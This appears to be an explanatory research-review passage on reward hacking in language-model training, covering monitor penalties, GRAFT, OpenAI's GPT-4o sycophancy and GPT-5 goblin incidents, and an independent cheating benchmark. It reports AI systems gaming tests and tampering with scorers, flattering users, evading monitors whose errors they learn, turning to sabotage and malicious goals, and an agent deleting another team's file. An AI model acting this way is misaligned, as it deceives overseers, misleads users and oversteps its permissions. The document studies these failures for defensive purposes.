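Penalizing a hack makes it less likely, while discarding it only avoids making it more likely. In one test, researchers discarded every successful hack using the true labels, which eliminated monitor errors, but four of the ten runs still ended up hacking. Failed attempts to replace the tests, and correct solutions that replaced them anyway, weren't labeled as hacks, so those rollouts stayed in training and made the behavior more common.

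Every coding run learned to hack without a monitor, and most still did with a simple penalty from the probe or the judge. To test how much the monitors' errors mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping true labels at random. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Real monitors tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, which gives the policy a pattern to learn that random mistakes lack.

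The monitor's accuracy still matters when its errors are random. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns an average reward of 1.55 before penalties. With a 90% accurate monitor, false alarms reduce this to 1.25, while a hack earns 0.8. At 70% accuracy, an honest attempt earns 0.65 and a hack earns 1.4. The two rewards are equal at 82.5% accuracy.

A heavier penalty suppressed hacking better, but it could also stop the policy from learning the task. Penalties of half the reward for a correct solution didn't prevent hacking. In the harshest setting, the penalty grew with the probe's hacking score and could reach twice that reward. In that setting, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers.

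Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. The untrained model solved these problems 49% of the time, compared with 20% for the original ones, and the model learned to hack in only 60% of unmonitored runs. More honest attempts succeeded, so hacks had less of an advantage.

The researchers then redesigned the interventions for the other two environments. They used easier tasks, made the monitors flag more responses, and replaced the judge with a stronger one. They also discarded the rollouts that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table shows the change in the hacking rate compared with no monitor.

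| Environment and monitor | Simple penalty | Redesigned intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both redesigned versions reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. But the probe needed a setting so sensitive that, in a test on medical responses, it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of everything else. A developer who discarded flagged rollouts would lose almost half of the honest ones. In the biographies, the judge suppressed hacking but didn't recover everything that a better reward would have taught. Wikipedia supported only 32% of the facts, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

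The ICML abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. This is a stronger result than in the full paper, which claims only that some interventions returned hacking to its level before training.

Training against a monitor can also make it less informative. In one coding run, a penalty based on a very sensitive probe prevented hacking from taking hold. When the researchers then tested the probe on known hacks, it caught 48%, down from 89% before the run. The training record looked like a complete success, but the developer would have had a much weaker alarm for any later hacking.

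### Isolating what flagged rollouts teach

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the reward unchanged and control where the policy stores what it learns. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two sets of new parameters to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
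2. The policy writes its rollouts with both adapters switched on.
3. A rollout that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters. A flagged rollout updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The retain adapter also trains alone on separate tasks that can't be hacked, so that the policy learns to work without the forget adapter.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

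The policy gains no reward by avoiding the monitor, because a flagged rollout earns as much as it would have without one.

In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution and a test to check it, and could cheat by changing either. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating. With a reward penalty, that kind disappeared, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts.

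With GRAFT, the policy cheated on 1.6% of attempts after the researchers deleted the forget adapter, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 79.2% of puzzles in a version of the task where cheating was impossible, up from 60.2%. (The paper's text puts the gain at about 16 points instead of 19.) When the researchers updated both adapters on every rollout and then deleted one, the policy cheated about 22% of the time, so the method needed the monitor's labels.

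It is less clear why GRAFT also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy already earned full reward from the kind the monitor flagged, so finding another would have added little. The forget adapter may also have absorbed some of what the retain adapter would otherwise have learned from unflagged cheating, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as weak.

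In six smaller environments with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT again reduced hacking more than penalties or discarding did, but its policies often learned the intended task less well than policies trained with a penalty. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and disappear when it is removed. GRAFT also doesn't make cheating less rewarding, so it can't help if the policy comes to cheat on every prompt and produces no honest rollouts to learn from.

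GRAFT isn't always better than simpler methods. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before release. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT when every puzzle allowed cheating, but about as well when only half did.

The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and only single-response tasks. The monitors were simple rules with known blind spots, not language-model judges, and the researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, but by having it imitate recorded coding sessions. When the prompt told it to cheat, this model never did, whereas a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods had similarly low cheating rates. The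 researchers trained each model only once.

Nobody has yet shown that GRAFT works with a learned reward model, where a monitor would have to recognise padding or flattery. A developer also has to add the adapters before the hacking begins. If an alarm goes off during a run without adapters, the hack is already in the main parameters, and the developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint before adding them.

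### Keeping one evaluator out of training

An evaluator's scores can overstate quality even if they never enter the reward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will be about 0.046 above the true quality on average, so a developer who picks that checkpoint and reports its score will overstate its quality. The same happens if the developer keeps adjusting a penalty until the evaluator's score improves.

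Developers should keep one evaluator, with its own prompts, that never influences training or the choice of checkpoint. They can use it to test the policy they intend to release. If the result is bad and they return to training, the evaluator has influenced the next version, so they need new prompts and preferably a new judge for the next final test.

The medical-chat experiment didn't follow this rule, because Wong and colleagues used Qwen3 235B to calculate the reward, to serve as one of the monitors, and to measure the results. People agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases, which makes large errors less likely but doesn't rule out a bias that grows during training.

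Wong and colleagues also found that a separate judge can lose accuracy. In three coding runs where Qwen3 235B applied the penalty, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. The final evaluation should therefore also include human ratings.

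## Which failures reached users, and why did testing miss them?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two training failures that reached ChatGPT users. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. From late 2025, its GPT-5 models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI attributes both failures at least partly to rewards that favoured behaviour nobody had meant to encourage. The accounts come from the company whose tests missed the problems, and outsiders can't check the data behind them.

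### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's models learn from several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the criteria for these rewards. Developers choose how much weight each reward gets.

The update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

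Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.4 points above an agreeable answer, while a reward based on user ratings scores the agreeable answer 0.7 points above the correction. If the main reward has a share $w$ of the total weight, the correction leads by

$$0.4\,w-0.7\,(1-w)$$

Suppose also that the reference model gives both answers equally often and that $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. With all the weight on the main reward, the best policy gives the agreeable answer 2% of the time. A change that moves 15% of the weight to user ratings raises this to 9%, which a developer might not notice. Three such changes together raise it to 72%.

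These numbers are invented. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, so we can't tell from its account how much the new reward contributed.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

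### Good results and a bad release

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
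| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but the evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good scores outweighed a few testers' unease. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

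A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and usage patterns, so it favoured the same agreeable answers as the new training reward. More users would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of their approval. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up can't show whether someone who enjoyed hearing that an impulsive plan was brilliant regrets the plan a month later.

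Maths and coding tests were unlikely to catch the flattery, since a model can flatter users without getting worse at either subject. KL divergence and response length would not have distinguished flattery from an intended change of personality. A general-purpose judge might have detected the flattery, unless it also rated agreeable answers highly.

A dedicated sycophancy test would plausibly have caught the problem. OpenAI could have run the 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues on the old and new versions of GPT-4o and compared the results. With the old version as a baseline, it would not have needed to decide how much warmth is appropriate in general.

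Factual questions alone might not have been enough, because much of the harm involved encouragement and emotional support. A better test would also include personal decisions. For example, in one prompt the user could plan to quit a job that afternoon after an argument, and in another the user's friend could have the same plan. If the new version approves of the plan much more often when it is the user's own, while the old version treats both prompts alike, the update has made the model more sycophantic.

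A bad result would also have needed the power to stop the release. OpenAI already ran evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. After the rollback, it committed to treating problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
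- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

### Goblins in GPT-5

The second failure was much less harmful but took longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the number of goblin mentions didn't seem alarming at the time.

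Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one option, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which partly explains the difference but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

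OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit.

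### Tracing the habit to a reward

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently favoured responses with those words, scoring them higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

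Comparing responses to the same task matters because responses to some tasks both mention goblins more often and score higher. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question about folklore, all scoring 0.8, and 100 answers to a question about tax, all scoring 0.4. Goblins appear in 50 of the folklore answers and two of the tax answers. If a developer pools the answers, those with goblins average 0.78 and those without average 0.54, although the word has no effect on the reward. Within each question, the difference is zero. GRPO also compares answers to the same question, so it would reinforce the word only if the scores differed within a question.

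OpenAI reports neither the number of datasets nor the size of the average difference. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the creature responses scoring higher in 16. If both kinds of response were equally likely to score higher and the datasets were independent, the creature responses would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely to occur by chance.

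The audit can't fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style around it. Responses that mention goblins may also contain more jokes, and the jokes may be raising the score. Researchers could test this by replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" and scoring the response again, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did with bold type and lists. If the score hardly changed, the word probably spread because it tended to appear in playful answers. In that case, the reward could still reinforce a different verbal habit after the word was removed from the training data.

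### How goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the share of responses mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from Nerdy training. A second cause that affected all responses could produce the same pattern, but the audit pointed to the Nerdy reward.

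Developers use some of a model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could then pass the habit of mentioning goblins to later models that learn to imitate those examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal habits, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

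This would explain how the habit survived the removal of the Nerdy personality. Removing the reward stops it from reinforcing mentions of goblins but leaves the old responses in the dataset. OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words.

### Which checks would have found the goblins?

A judge that rates one response at a time would probably have missed the problem, because a single mention of a goblin can be harmless or even charming. OpenAI said that benchmark scores and training metrics gave no clear warning either. Measures of variety based on meaning would hardly change if a model kept giving different advice but called every difficulty a goblin. The repetition becomes obvious only across responses to many unrelated prompts.

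A developer could have found it by counting how often each word appears at successive checkpoints and listing the words that have grown most. But a small test with neutral prompts might produce too few goblins to notice. Suppose the word appears in three of every 10,000 ChatGPT responses. If mentions are divided as OpenAI found, it appears in about 80 of every 10,000 responses with the Nerdy prompt and one of every 10,000 without it. A test of 1,000 ordinary responses would most likely contain no goblins, while 1,000 Nerdy responses would contain about eight. Developers therefore need to test each personality separately.

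Counting words also produces false alarms. If a program tests 50,000 words and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an alert by accident, it will raise about 50 meaningless alerts. Other alerts will have harmless explanations, as the frogs did. People would have to review the list, but they wouldn't need to guess in advance that the problem was goblins.

OpenAI's comparison of rewards could have given an earlier warning. It uses only the responses and scores that training already produces, so a developer could run it on every common word during training. If responses containing a word repeatedly score higher than responses to the same problems without it, the word is likely to spread, even if it is still rare. Running the comparison on samples from the reference model could reveal this pattern before training, provided the word appears in them often enough.

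OpenAI measured the 175% increase soon after GPT-5.1 launched but didn't find the reward responsible until after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5's training had already started. A rare habit may not justify delaying a release, but an increase that large is worth tracing to its cause before the next model trains on the previous one's responses.

### Can worse habits spread in the same way?

The goblin case shows that a habit learned under one reward can appear where that reward doesn't apply. Researchers have found similar effects with cheating, though mostly in models trained on graded tasks rather than with a learned preference reward.

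thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat. At the same point in training, it began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research, although Anthropic hadn't trained it to do any of these. Presenting the cheating as acceptable during training prevented this wider change, even though the model still learned to cheat. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic research published in August 2026 also found that models which learn to cheat in training can go on to more serious misaligned behaviour.

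Minor cheating can also lead to more harmful cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks with minor consequences raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious consequences from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the model didn't have to generalise very far. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how often a model would learn such cheating from a flawed reward.

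*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models do the right thing for the wrong reason. In one example, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, so it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. According to Apollo Research, where several members of the team work, reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward more as training continues. Such a model may act against its developers' intentions when it believes that doing so will earn more reward.

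There is less evidence that a preference reward has effects this serious. In the goblin case, a figure of speech spread, and OpenAI doesn't report that the models became more deceptive or harmful as it did.

### Independent tests of released models

Most public information about these failures comes from developers' own tests, which can miss serious problems. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release auditing missed the severe misalignment it later found when investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Gray Swan, a safety and security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public record of independent tests in December 2026.

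The reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often models cheat when they act as agents on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

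The rates varied widely. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, and the others come directly from Gray Swan.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
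| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. But Google DeepMind's models varied widely, so the developer's name doesn't reliably predict how a particular model behaves.

The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a rate of 4% could mean that a model always cheats in one scenario, which its developer may be able to fix, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them.

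Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full control over the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Its tests are therefore more independent than a developer's own, but it still has commercial ties to AI developers. It carries out private evaluations for them, and it worked with NVIDIA, which releases its own models, on 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks.

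A low rate on the reward-hacking benchmark doesn't show that a model's preference rewards were sound, because a model that never tampers with a scorer may still flatter its users or mention goblins throughout its answers. The tracker has a separate sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. The tracker's nine risk areas don't include loss of variety.
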